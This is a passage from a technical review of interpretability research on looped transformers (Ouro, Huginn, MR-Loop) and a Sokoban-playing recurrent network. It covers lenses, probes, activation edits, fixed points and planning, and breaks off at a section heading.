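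$$\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\left(h_k^{(t)} - h_k^{(t+2)}\right) = \frac{h_k^{(1)} + h_k^{(2)} - h_k^{(T-1)} - h_k^{(T)}}{T-2}$$

All the middle terms in the average over passes cancel. Suppose a coordinate is 0 before a relation is used, 1 on the pass that uses it, and −1 afterwards. For relation 6 in a run of 20 passes, the coordinate is 2 higher in the live state than in the consumed state. The average over passes is $2/18 \approx 0.11$, and it contains no term from pass 6.

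Averaging the states themselves is no better. The coordinate averages −0.65 for relation 6 and −0.25 for relation 14. On pass 14, however, its actual value is −1 for relation 6, which is consumed, and 1 for relation 14, which is live.

An edit that helps on one pass can do harm on another. When the researchers restored the earlier live state of a relation the model had just used, the model applied the relation again in 54 of 59 cases on 20-token inputs. Adding the direction on every pass would therefore probably make the model repeat relations it has already used.

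Liang and colleagues also found the effect of the consumed state in three other MR-Loop models that they trained separately. In two of them, the edits changed both attention and the predicted state as expected. In the third, the edits redirected attention, but the researchers didn't establish that the next state changed too.

### Two ways to carry a walk

In MR-Loop, the marker holds the current entity and the relation tokens determine the next move. Liang and colleagues confirmed this division by replacing the marker's state with one from another prompt. On hop 14, the model applied the original prompt's relation to the other prompt's entity in 95.2% of the cases where this gave a different result. A similar test, the different-cycle test, mostly failed in the models of Sesodia and colleagues. MR-Loop may have succeeded because it receives the input again on every pass, which leaves the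 marker less to store, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Their other design, DR-Loop, receives the input only once and is trained with a random number of passes. It represents the walk differently, with the first entity becoming readable at the position of the first relation, the second entity at that of the second relation, and so on. Each pass extends the walk by one or two positions along the input.

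Here the entity states become less useful with time. The researchers took the state that represents the second entity on a walk and copied it to the current front. When they used the state from the pass where the entity first became readable, the model gave the correct next entity a probability of 0.650. With the state from five passes later, the probability was 0.038, although the model's output layer still identified the entity in 96.9% of cases. Adding a direction from the later states to the earlier ones raised the probability to 0.698. A probe trained on all passes together could find the same entity in both states and miss that the model can continue from only one of them.

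State quality also limits how long an input MR-Loop can handle. Its final-answer accuracy was 100% with 12 input tokens, 70.3% with 20 and 1.6% with 30. To find the cause, Liang and colleagues paired 30-token inputs with versions cut off after 20 tokens. Both versions share hops 12 to 19, and the model got 5.5% of these right on the long inputs. Replacing the marker's state with the one from the short version, just before the tested pass, raised this to 83.6%. The block could still perform these hops, but on long inputs it received a state it couldn't use.

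Sometimes a model gives correct answers without representing every intermediate state. In one task, the model multiplies a running number by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so later results don't depend on which of them came before. MR-Loop handled inputs longer than those in training on this task, but the early intermediate numbers were hard to read. When the task uses remainders after division by 11 and excludes 0 as a multiplier, the same input never takes two different numbers to the same result. MR-Loop also handled longer inputs on this version, and nearly the whole sequence of intermediate numbers was readable.

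A cycle has no such shortcut, because every node has exactly one predecessor. This may be partly why intermediate nodes are often so easy to read in models trained on cycles. The same methods could reveal less in a language model solving a problem that requires fewer distinctions to be preserved.

### Language models that settle into a cycle

Ordinary text doesn't come with a correct intermediate state for every pass, so Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues measured how the states and attention patterns themselves change (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). They ran 256 math problems from GSM8K through four looped language models: Ouro (1.4 billion parameters), Huginn, Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model.

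They took the state after 128 passes as an approximate end point and measured how far each layer's state was from it on earlier passes. Huginn, Parcae and the looped Llama approached it quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

A loop has reached a *fixed point* when another pass no longer changes its state. For a block with layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$, this means

$$X = B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(X)) \cdots)$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that $Y = B_1(X)$ is also a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer. Each layer thus has its own resting state, and the model repeats the same cycle of states on every pass. This cycle lies within a single pass, unlike the four-pass cycle that Step-Decomposed Influence helped find in the parity model. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did not settle, and some of these circled among several states over successive passes.

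Attention has to settle along with the state. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for one head in a given layer,

$$\lVert \alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1} \rVert \le \frac{b\,\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\, \lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $X_t$ is the head's input on pass $t$, $b$ is an upper limit on the size of that input, $\kappa$ measures the size of the weights that produce the pattern, and $d$ is the head's dimension. If the state barely changes, the pattern can't change much either. The converse doesn't follow, and Ouro is an example. Over the first eight passes, each of its layers had attention patterns similar to its own on other passes, even though its state kept drifting. On later passes, the patterns diverged as well.

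The researchers also compared the passes with ordinary networks. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 (every position attends to a single token) to 1 (attention is even). In ordinary models, this measure rises and falls in a characteristic pattern from the first layer to the last. In the looped models, it often followed a similar pattern within each pass, including any layers before and after the loop. The average correlation with a comparable ordinary model was 0.89 for the looped Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn.

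The result for Llama is the least surprising, because it started from the weights of an ordinary model, while Parcae and Ouro learned their patterns in looped training. Where the resemblance holds, each pass looks like a repetition of a whole ordinary network rather than one section of a deeper one. But attention spread is a coarse measure, and two layers can have the same spread while computing different things.

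Whether a looped transformer settles to a fixed point depends partly on its design. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained models and found that none reached a proper fixed point unless the input was fed in again on each pass. Most designs that did this settled, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers prevented settling even when the input was fed in again.

In a further experiment, they trained versions of a small Parcae model that multiply the old state by a fixed number $\rho$ on each pass. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model's predictions and attention spread stayed stable well beyond the 16 passes used in training. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the predictions got worse and the attention spread drifted. Stability therefore affects whether a layer keeps behaving the same way on extra passes, at least in this small model.

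### When passes can be pooled

Stable attention seems hard to reconcile with models that move step by step along a cycle, since each move requires heads to attend to a new position. Part of the explanation is that the studies emphasise different passes. A model that moves along a cycle can also settle, but only after it reaches the answer, and not always then. In the paired experiment by Wu and colleagues, all five models trained on final answers kept the answer when they made an extra pass, while the five with step-by-step training moved on to the next node.

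Huginn also improves before it levels off. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions from its states, and the probes' accuracy rose for about ten passes. Most of the 128 passes in the researchers' stability measurements come after that.

The measures also differ. Suppose a head attends only to relation 6 on one pass and only to relation 7 on the next. Its attention spread is 0 both times, so this measure can't detect the move that advances the walk. Comparing whole attention patterns can detect the move, but the measured change may be small. If each of 200 positions attends to a single token, two patterns that disagree everywhere are $\sqrt{400} = 20$ apart by the measure that Blayney and colleagues used. If they disagree only at the position that produces the answer, the distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. Averaging over heads and prompts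 can make such a change even harder to see.

This could explain the two results for Ouro. In the letter task, 16 of the model's 768 heads were enough to switch the answer, and their patterns from the second pass were useless on the fourth. A difference in so few heads would hardly affect an average over all of them. The comparison is indirect, though, because Wu and colleagues used a larger version of Ouro, which they fine-tuned and steered. Measuring both average similarity and the effect of exchanging patterns on the same model and prompts would show whether this explanation is right.

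Pooling across passes is easiest to justify after a loop has settled. Once researchers have checked that successive passes barely differ for the tokens they are studying, they can average a layer's activations or attention patterns over the late passes. Each layer of the block still needs its own average, because each settles into a different state. Before the loop settles, researchers can align passes by a relevant event, as Liang and colleagues did with the pass on which the model uses a relation. Broad properties such as attention spread may be stable enough to average even at this stage, but the average then describes a layer's general behavior rather than its computation on a particular problem.

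Swapping activations between passes is a more direct check. If the output stays the same, the passes are interchangeable for that output and that kind of prompt. In the letter task, swapping the activations of Ouro's heads between passes changed the output.

Even at a fixed point, the effects of interventions need more careful interpretation than activations do. If the loop shrinks disturbances, as in the fading carry-over model, ablating a head on a late pass changes the final state more than ablating it on an early pass, even though the head does the same thing on both passes.

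## Looped transformers: how far a reading or an edit carries

A readout that works on one pass of a looped model, or in one of its layers, may fail on the next. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Huginn, a model with two opening layers, a repeating four-layer core, and two closing layers called the *coda*. Lu and colleagues ran the core 16 times and compared the logit lens with a *coda lens*, which sends the state through the coda before applying the output layer, as the model does after its last pass.

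On 100 arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, neither the logit lens nor the coda lens worked after every layer of the core. After the fourth layer, the logit lens listed words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens listed digits. After the first layer, the logit lens listed mostly digits, and the coda lens listed words like "answer" and "clarification". In normal use the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, which may be why the coda lens works best there.

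Lu and colleagues also looked for a hidden chain of thought. They chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, 6 should become readable before 7 if the model works in stages. Both results rose quickly in the rankings, and the final one was generally ahead. The order reversed around pass 6 in most examples, and the researchers left this reversal for later work. Without written reasoning, more passes raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, after which it levelled off. Accuracy was 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

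They find little evidence of a legible hidden chain of thought but don't rule one out. Huginn is a weak test case because it answered only 19% of the full set of arithmetic questions correctly. Some of the 67 correct answers may have been guesses, with no stages to find.

### A lens made of average derivatives

The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied to ordinary transformers, doesn't read a state directly, as the logit lens does, but estimates how it will affect a later one. For a source layer $v$ and a later target $t$, the lens is the average derivative

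$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

over many passages of text. Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates its contribution to the target, and the output layer turns the result into a list of words. The matrix also works in reverse. If $u$ is a word's vector in the output layer, then $d = J_v^\top u / \lVert J_v^\top u \rVert$ is the direction in the earlier state that most promotes that word later. Researchers can add this direction, remove it or exchange it for another word's.

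An average derivative is informative only where the derivatives agree across texts. If raising the source by 1 raises the target by 1 in half the texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is 0, even though the source affects the target in every text. Over long distances, the derivatives for most directions cancel in this way.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the method to Ouro-2.6B (48 layers, 4 passes), Huginn (16 passes) and, for comparison, Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They treat each run of a layer as a separate *virtual layer*, which gives Ouro 192 virtual layers and Huginn 68. With layers and passes counted from zero, layer $\ell$ on pass $p$ of Ouro is virtual layer $48p + \ell$, so layer 10 on the third pass ($p = 2$) is virtual layer 106.

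The numbering matters even for recording activations. Researchers usually attach a hook to each layer, a small function that stores the layer's output every time the layer runs. If the hook stores each output under the layer's name, every pass overwrites the one before. An ordinary recorder on Ouro therefore returns 48 states, as expected from a 48-layer model, but all of them come from the last pass, and the program gives no error message. Wang and Reid avoided this by using a separate hook for each run of a layer. *The Ignition Index* (2026) also collects Huginn's activations on every pass.

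They describe other errors that corrupt the results just as silently. One way of setting Huginn's number of passes turns off gradient tracking for every pass, so all derivatives through the loop are exactly zero. Researchers also have to fix the seed for Huginn's random starting state. They can check whether a layer's recorded activations differ between passes, and whether the last recorded state reproduces the model's actual output.

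### The country shaped like a boot

Wang and Reid's main example is the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To complete it, the model has to infer Italy, which the prompt never mentions. They chose pairs of states that both represented Italy and tested whether the concept was still present after the lens mapped the earlier state to the later one.

| From and to | Virtual layers crossed | Overall match of the states (cosine) | Italy recoverable? |
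|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a pass to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of pass 2 to middle of pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Italy was lost between Ouro's passes even though the states as a whole matched better than in Qwen. As a result, a lens aimed at the end of pass 4 shows only punctuation on the first three passes, and a researcher might conclude that they are empty. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for each pass, aimed at the end of that pass. On pass 1, the lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". On pass 2 it showed Italy, which remained readable on passes 3 and 4.

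They trace the loss to Ouro's training, which applies the output layer at the end of every pass and scores the result. The state must be in a word-like form by then, and the next pass converts it back into one suited to further computation. Logit lens results support this account, since the lens's top word matches the next token the model produces at 64–71% of positions at the ends of passes but only 1–7% in the middle. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, also found that predictions at the ends of passes soon approach the final one. In the smaller Ouro-1.4B, the divergence from the final prediction fell from 0.71 bits after the first pass to 0.013 after the third.

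The table is limited as evidence about the boundary between passes because it follows a single riddle and because the paths between passes were longer than those within a pass. Qwen kept Italy over 39 layers, which suggests that distance wasn't the cause, but Qwen is a different and much larger model. The information could also have crossed the boundary in a form that an average linear map misses, so the map's failure doesn't show that the information disappeared.

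Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, give more direct evidence that each of Ouro's passes needs input in a form specific to that pass. They skipped the first three passes for the current token and fed its initial word vector into pass 4. Ouro-2.6B then predicted the same next token as the full model at 75.1% of positions, compared with 99.2% when pass 4 received the true output of pass 3. A fixed linear map from the word vector to the input pass 4 normally receives raised agreement to 91.9%, so much of the failure came from the form of the input rather than from missing computation.

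In a fine-tuned version of the model, they also combined stored *keys*, which help determine where a head attends, from one pass with stored values from another. With keys from pass 1 and values from pass 4, the model's prediction never matched the full model's.

### How Huginn keeps an answer readable

Huginn has no such conversion between passes. For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", a lens aimed at the end of pass 4 ranked Tokyo first on passes 2 and 3. A lens aimed at pass 8 did so on pass 7, one aimed at pass 12 on passes 10 and 11, and one aimed at the end of the model on passes 14 and 15. Each lens works only within one or two passes of its target, so any one alone would suggest that the answer appears shortly before that target. Together they show that Tokyo is readable from pass 2 or 3 onwards.

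The two studies of Huginn got conflicting results with the logit lens. Wang and Reid found that the lens gave the actual next token the highest probability after the core's fourth layer, where it worked worst for Lu and colleagues. Wang and Reid averaged over all positions in eight chat conversations, while Lu and colleagues read only the last position of arithmetic questions. The best layer for a lens may therefore depend on the text as well as the model.

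Tokyo could stay readable because the state stores it or because each pass recomputes it. Huginn's core receives the encoded prompt at the start of every pass, so Wang and Reid tested weakening and removing this input. When they reduced it to a quarter of its strength or less, none of eight prompts gave its original next token, even when the reduction applied only to the last four passes. When they removed the input from pass 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 on that pass and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. This test is hard to interpret because the core never ran without its input in training and may simply have broken down.

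A fairer test is to replace the input partway through the run. The researchers did this with three pairs of prompts, each pair differing in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the switch came at pass 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked near the top within about four.

The fading carry-over model, $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + a_t$, behaves the same way. If the input $a_t$ is 1 at every step, the state settles at 2 and stays there. If we add 1 to the state at a single step, only a sixteenth of that change remains four steps later. But if the input changes to 3 and stays there, the state moves towards 6 and covers 94% of the distance in four steps. So a value can be readable on every pass of a loop even when a one-time change to the state fades within a few passes.

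Other measurements suggest that Huginn resembles this model. It usually settles towards a fixed point, as the previous section described. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) also found that Huginn was the only one of five model configurations that shrank small disturbances. Wang and Reid describe Ouro as rebuilding its content and Huginn as carrying it forward. This matches what a lens shows, but Huginn also recomputes its content on every pass. Unlike Ouro, Huginn keeps that content in a stable form and needs the prompt again each time.

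### How long an edit has to last

To test edits, Wang and Reid used prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, and exchanged that concept's lens direction for another's. For example, exchanging France for Italy in a question about a capital should change the answer from Paris to Rome. They edited the middle layers of passes 2 to 4 in Ouro, and the stretches (which they call "windows") before the last three lens targets in Huginn. The table shows how many answers changed as intended, out of 48 for each category. The total includes a fourth category, numbers, in which no answer changed.

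| Where the edit applied | Countries | Months | Animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, passes 2 to 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| Ouro, pass 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| Ouro, pass 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, last window only | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

In Ouro, a sustained intervention worked best, and editing pass 3 alone succeeded in 29% of trials. When editing pass 2 alone failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that pass, then fell to 44 by pass 4 as later passes restored the original answer to first place. When editing pass 4 alone failed, the edit came too late. The original answer was already in first place when the pass began, and the edit raised the new one only to rank 11.

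Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro must cover every remaining pass. The totals support this, but the results for countries don't, because editing one pass changed almost as many answers as editing three. The researchers note that the directions for different countries overlap less than those for months (average cosine similarity 0.36 against 0.67), which could make countries easier to exchange. But this doesn't explain the results for animals, whose directions overlap only slightly more than those for countries (0.39), yet editing three passes changed many more answers than editing one. Strengthening the edit didn't have the same effect as extending it to more passes, and doubling the strength on all three passes reduced the total to 7%.

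In Huginn, only edits in the last window mattered. Wang and Reid suggest this is because a lens direction is valid only near its own target. Fading of the edit may matter as much, since several passes follow the second-to-last window and each one receives the original prompt again. Huginn's total is also low because the model answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit, compared with 66% for Ouro.

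### One direction or ten

Ablation gave a similar pattern at first. Wang and Reid removed the lens direction of the concept each question was about and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct. Then they removed the ten directions at each position that together best reconstructed the state there.

| Where the ablation applied | Answers kept, one direction | Answers kept, ten directions |
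|---|---|---|
| Ouro, passes 2 to 4 | 71% | 0% |
| Ouro, pass 2 only | 100% | 14% |
| Ouro, pass 4 only | 76% | 0% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 61% | 4% |
| Huginn, last window only | 61% | 0% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 100% | 96% |

Removing one direction on Ouro's pass 2 changed no answers, but when ten were removed, the model lost 36 of 42 answers. Wang and Reid infer that later passes can restore a single missing direction but not the wider set, so the first result doesn't show that the concept is unimportant on that pass. In Huginn, even the wider ablation in the second-to-last window had almost no effect, as one would expect if later passes recompute the content from the prompt.

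Removing ten directions of randomly chosen words left 88% of Ouro's answers and 93% of Huginn's intact, so the damage doesn't come from the number of directions alone. But the ten chosen directions account for as much of the state as possible, and ten random ones probably account for much less. Part of the effect on pass 2 could therefore come from removing more of the state. A control that changes the state by the same amount would test this.

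### Putting a concept into words

In the verbal-report test, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model had already computed and was about to express. They counted the edit as a success if the new concept was among the model's five most likely words. The edit succeeded in 124 of 126 trials (98%) on Huginn, 80% on Ouro and 69% on Qwen.

A second test injected a concept that the model was not computing and asked the model what it was thinking of. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 words, although the strongest injections improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. In Ouro, the injected concept became the most likely word in 31% of cases. The concept "lightning", for example, rose from rank 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn. Qwen also failed this test, so greater size didn't help.

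Wang and Reid suggest that training explains the difference. Ouro learned to produce a usable prediction at the end of every pass, so it learned to turn the content of each pass into words. Huginn's training scored only the output after the coda, but the number of passes varied, so the output layer still had to handle states from many depths. That may be enough to redirect a concept already on its way to the output, but not to express a new one.

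The two tests also edit different positions in the text. The verbal-report edit applies at every position, including the one where the model produces its answer. The injection applies only to the user's instruction, so attention has to carry the concept from there to the answer. Edits in Huginn fade within about two passes, which may be too soon for attention to do this. Making both edits at the same positions would show whether it matters that the concept is new.

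Comparing two models isn't enough to establish the role of training. Ouro and Huginn differ in which outputs were scored during training, but also in whether the prompt re-enters the loop, how many layers repeat, how many passes they make and what data they were trained on. Any of these differences could affect how long an edit lasts or whether a model can report a concept. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning, gave nearly the same results as the original. The pattern therefore persists after fine-tuning, but this model isn't an independent case because it shares the original's architecture and initial training.

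Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, show one way to separate these factors. They trained small looped models on the same arithmetic task and varied the weight given to the loss on each pass. This changed the intermediate states as well as when the model stopped. They didn't test edits. Researchers could do so by repeating Wang and Reid's interventions on models that differ only in this weighting, and on others that differ only in whether the prompt re-enters.

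### Trends that come from the lens

A lens can also create an apparent trend over passes. For a question about the largest land animal, Wang and Reid counted the readable words at every virtual layer of Huginn. With four lenses, the count per layer rose through the run, as if the model were gathering content. But the later layers were closer to their lens targets, which alone makes more words readable. When they fitted a lens for the end of every pass, the total count rose from 638 to 1,622, every layer had readable words, and the count per layer leveled off after the first few passes.

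To compare passes fairly, researchers have to read each one at the same distance from its target. The shared weights reduce the work this takes. In Huginn, Wang and Reid found that lenses fitted for passes 8 and 12 were almost identical at matching distances (cosine similarity 0.9991) but not when the distances differed by one pass (0.43), so a lens from one pass works on another if its target is equally far away. In Ouro, the lenses were similar but not interchangeable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.885 at matching distances.

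Averaging derivatives over texts before combining passes can cause another error. For a single text, the derivative over two passes is the product of the derivatives over each, but this doesn't hold for averages. If both derivatives are 1 for one text and −1 for another, their product is 1 for both texts and so averages 1. But each derivative averages 0, so the product of the averages is 0. Wang and Reid compared lenses fitted over a long distance with products of shorter ones. In Ouro, combining lenses at the ends of passes gave nearly the same matrix as fitting one directly (cosine similarity 0.94 to 1.00). In Huginn the similarity was only 0.25 to 0.84, so long-range lenses have to be fitted directly.

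Even a well-placed lens reveals only content that influences the target. If a model holds a word in memory for later use, the word may not affect the next token, and the lens will then not show it. Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of words and could read only 0.7 to 2.4 words on average. A different way of reading the same states roughly doubled these numbers, so the numbers reflect the readout more than the models' memory.

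### What the output layer ignores

Scoring the output on every pass doesn't control everything in the carried state. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, showed this for the length of the state vector. Most output layers begin with a normalisation that divides the vector by its size. Write the state as $H = su$, where $s$ is its size and $u$ its direction. If the prediction depends only on $u$, the loss $\mathcal{L}(e^{a}H)$ is the same for every $a$, and setting its derivative at $a = 0$ to zero gives

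$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(H),\, H \rangle = 0$$

The immediate loss on a pass therefore gives no signal to make the state longer or shorter. The loop can still change its length. In a common design, each pass normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised state:

$$F(su) = su + b(u)$$

The size of $b(u)$ doesn't depend on $s$, so the same output turns a long vector less than a short one. The change in direction is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

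Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters and scored the output on each of four passes. With a normalised output layer, the final states reached average lengths of 39,207 and 56,051. Without normalisation, the average lengths were 44 and 77. In the larger model with the normalised output layer, extra passes had almost no effect, with perplexity at 4.98 after one pass and 4.97 after four. Without normalisation, perplexity fell from 4.68 to 4.55.

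The length of the state affects both edits and measurements of change. Adding a vector of length 10 to a state of length 100 can turn it noticeably, but adding the same vector to a state of length 50,000 hardly changes its direction. A steering experiment with a fixed strength could therefore make later passes look unimportant only because their states are longer. The extreme lengths come from models without normalisation between passes. Ouro normalises between passes, so it should avoid this drift. But its output layer is also insensitive to length. Multiplying the final state of the released Ouro-1.4B by anything from 0.1 to 10 left the loss essentially unchanged.

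The output layer can also make early passes look worse than they are. Dau and colleagues studied a 543-million-parameter model that was always trained with eight passes through its repeated blocks. Its loss was 1.43 nats lower with eight passes than with one. They then adjusted the temperature of the predictions separately for each number of passes, which corrects overconfidence without changing how the model ranks possible words. This removed 25.6% of the gap, so at least a quarter of the apparent benefit of more passes came from an output layer poorly suited to the earlier states.

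In Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of passes, the correction made almost no difference. A training experiment supports this explanation. After 1,000 further steps with a varying number of passes, the share of the gap due to poor calibration fell from 29.9% to 5.1%, while the same amount of training with a fixed number of passes left it nearly unchanged.

### Answers that appear suddenly

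An answer's jump to first place on a single pass is weak evidence of a moment of insight on its own, because rank can change suddenly while the answer's lead over its strongest rival grows steadily. If that lead goes from −1.5 to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 over four passes, the answer takes first place on the third pass, even though the lead grew by the same amount each time.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) therefore measured the size of the lead as well as the rank. It used a looped model with 30 million parameters, trained to answer questions by chaining invented facts. The correct answer typically took first place on pass 1 for questions that needed one fact and on pass 4 for those that needed ten. On that pass, the gap between the two leading words usually changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits. In 96% of cases, this jump exceeded 90% of the changes on comparable passes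 where the answer came close to first place without reaching it. The jump is thus more than an effect of ranking, although the comparison includes only 71 of these near-miss passes, all from questions that needed at least six facts.

It is less clear that the hidden computation was equally sudden. Lam-Muir first reported that the state moved unusually little on the pass where the answer appeared, but withdrew the claim because the raw distance between states includes changes in length, which the output layer ignores. Measured by direction alone, the state turned sharply on that pass and much less afterwards. About 96% of the later movement, in squared distance, was a change in length. With the output layer's normalisation applied, the turn was 1.46 times the earlier movement, just below the threshold of 1.5 that Lam-Muir had set in advance.

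The output layer also never revealed the intermediate facts in the chain. That is consistent with a hidden calculation that becomes readable only at the end, but a trained probe might find facts that the output layer misses. The results come from one small model and one type of task, and the two training runs used the same random seed. Lam-Muir didn't test whether the model uses the jump in later computation.

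## A recurrent network that plans: the Sokoban studies

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A Sokoban player has to find a route and reject others, while looped transformers trained on graph tasks only have to follow given links. Researchers have traced how one recurrent network finds and rejects routes, down to groups of individual weights.

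The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns from rewards alone and has no built-in model of the game's rules. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and 1.29 million parameters. Each layer's state holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The values of any one of these numbers across all squares form a *channel*, which can be displayed as a map of the board. The layers update these maps with *kernels*, small grids of weights used to compute a square's new value from the values at that square and its neighbours.

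Before every move in the game, the network runs its three layers three times. Each run is a *tick*. If $x_m$ is the board before move $m$ and $F$ is one run through the three layers, then

$$h_{m,n} = F(h_{m,n-1},\, x_m) \quad (n = 1, 2, 3), \qquad h_{m+1,0} = h_{m,3}$$

and the network chooses its move from $h_{m,3}$. The state therefore changes on two clocks. Between ticks the board stays the same, so any change in the state comes from further computation. Between moves the board changes as well. If part of a planned route vanishes from the state after a move, the network may have rejected it, or the agent may simply have carried it out. Researchers can separate the two clocks by holding the agent still for a few moves. Each of these *thinking steps* adds three ticks without changing the board.

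### Reading a plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC(3,3). They then trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". They compared these probes, which used the network's state after the last tick of a move, with probes that used the raw board. The table gives F1 scores for the third layer, averaged over the five possible answers. A score of 1 means that every prediction is right.

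| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Network state, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network state, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the input improves the raw-board probe a lot but the probe on the network's state only a little. So the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square's position in the state.

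Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five moves at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the one-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. The scores rose over the ticks. This alone doesn't show that the plans got better, because the score measures how well a plan matches what the agent later does. A network that settled on a bad plan at the first tick and carried it out would also score well.

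Results are more convincing on levels built so that the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent still has to enter. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridors were ten squares long and three when they were fourteen. We would expect this if the plan grows along the corridor square by square.

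Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another DRC(3,3) at the same time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 moves ahead. They excluded the first five moves of each episode from the probe's data because the plan was still forming. Giving the agent six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. Without these steps, the agent placed its first box about four moves too early in the levels that it solved only with them.

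### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes moves in a cycle, returning to a square it has just left without touching a box, although every move incurs a small penalty. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues called this *pacing* and argued that it gives the network more ticks before an irreversible push. Most cycles began in the first five moves, and six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 moves were the same as before.

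In a further experiment, they trained versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent stood still, while the total number of moves it spent standing or circling stayed roughly constant.

The plan also improved faster during cycles. Its F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per move, compared with 0.60 at the same points in other episodes. This is weaker evidence, because plans were worse when a cycle began (51% against 68%) and so had more room to improve.

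Pacing makes it harder to compare runs by move number. By move 10, one agent may have placed a box while another has only walked in circles, although both networks have run for 30 ticks. Aligning runs by an event, such as the first push, would avoid this problem.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. At every move, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the short route's squares. They also added a vector for moving along the long route to the activations at its first square, until the agent or box had passed it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of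 similar length.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained directions clearly work better, but the control results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Disturbing the short route may be enough to send the agent the other way.

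In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary difficult levels, edited only the current square, and checked the effect on the agent's action. Edits to the box plan had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a case counted as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level. Edits to the plan for the agent's own route succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures. These rates are far below those of Bush and colleagues, who edited a whole route and continued the edits from move to move.

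Shorter edits often wore off. In a nearly empty level, the researchers used an edit to steer a box along a detour for four moves. When they removed the edit on the fifth move, the network switched to a shorter route. They suggest that the edits may be fragile because the unedited squares still contain the old plan.

### Channels that hold the route

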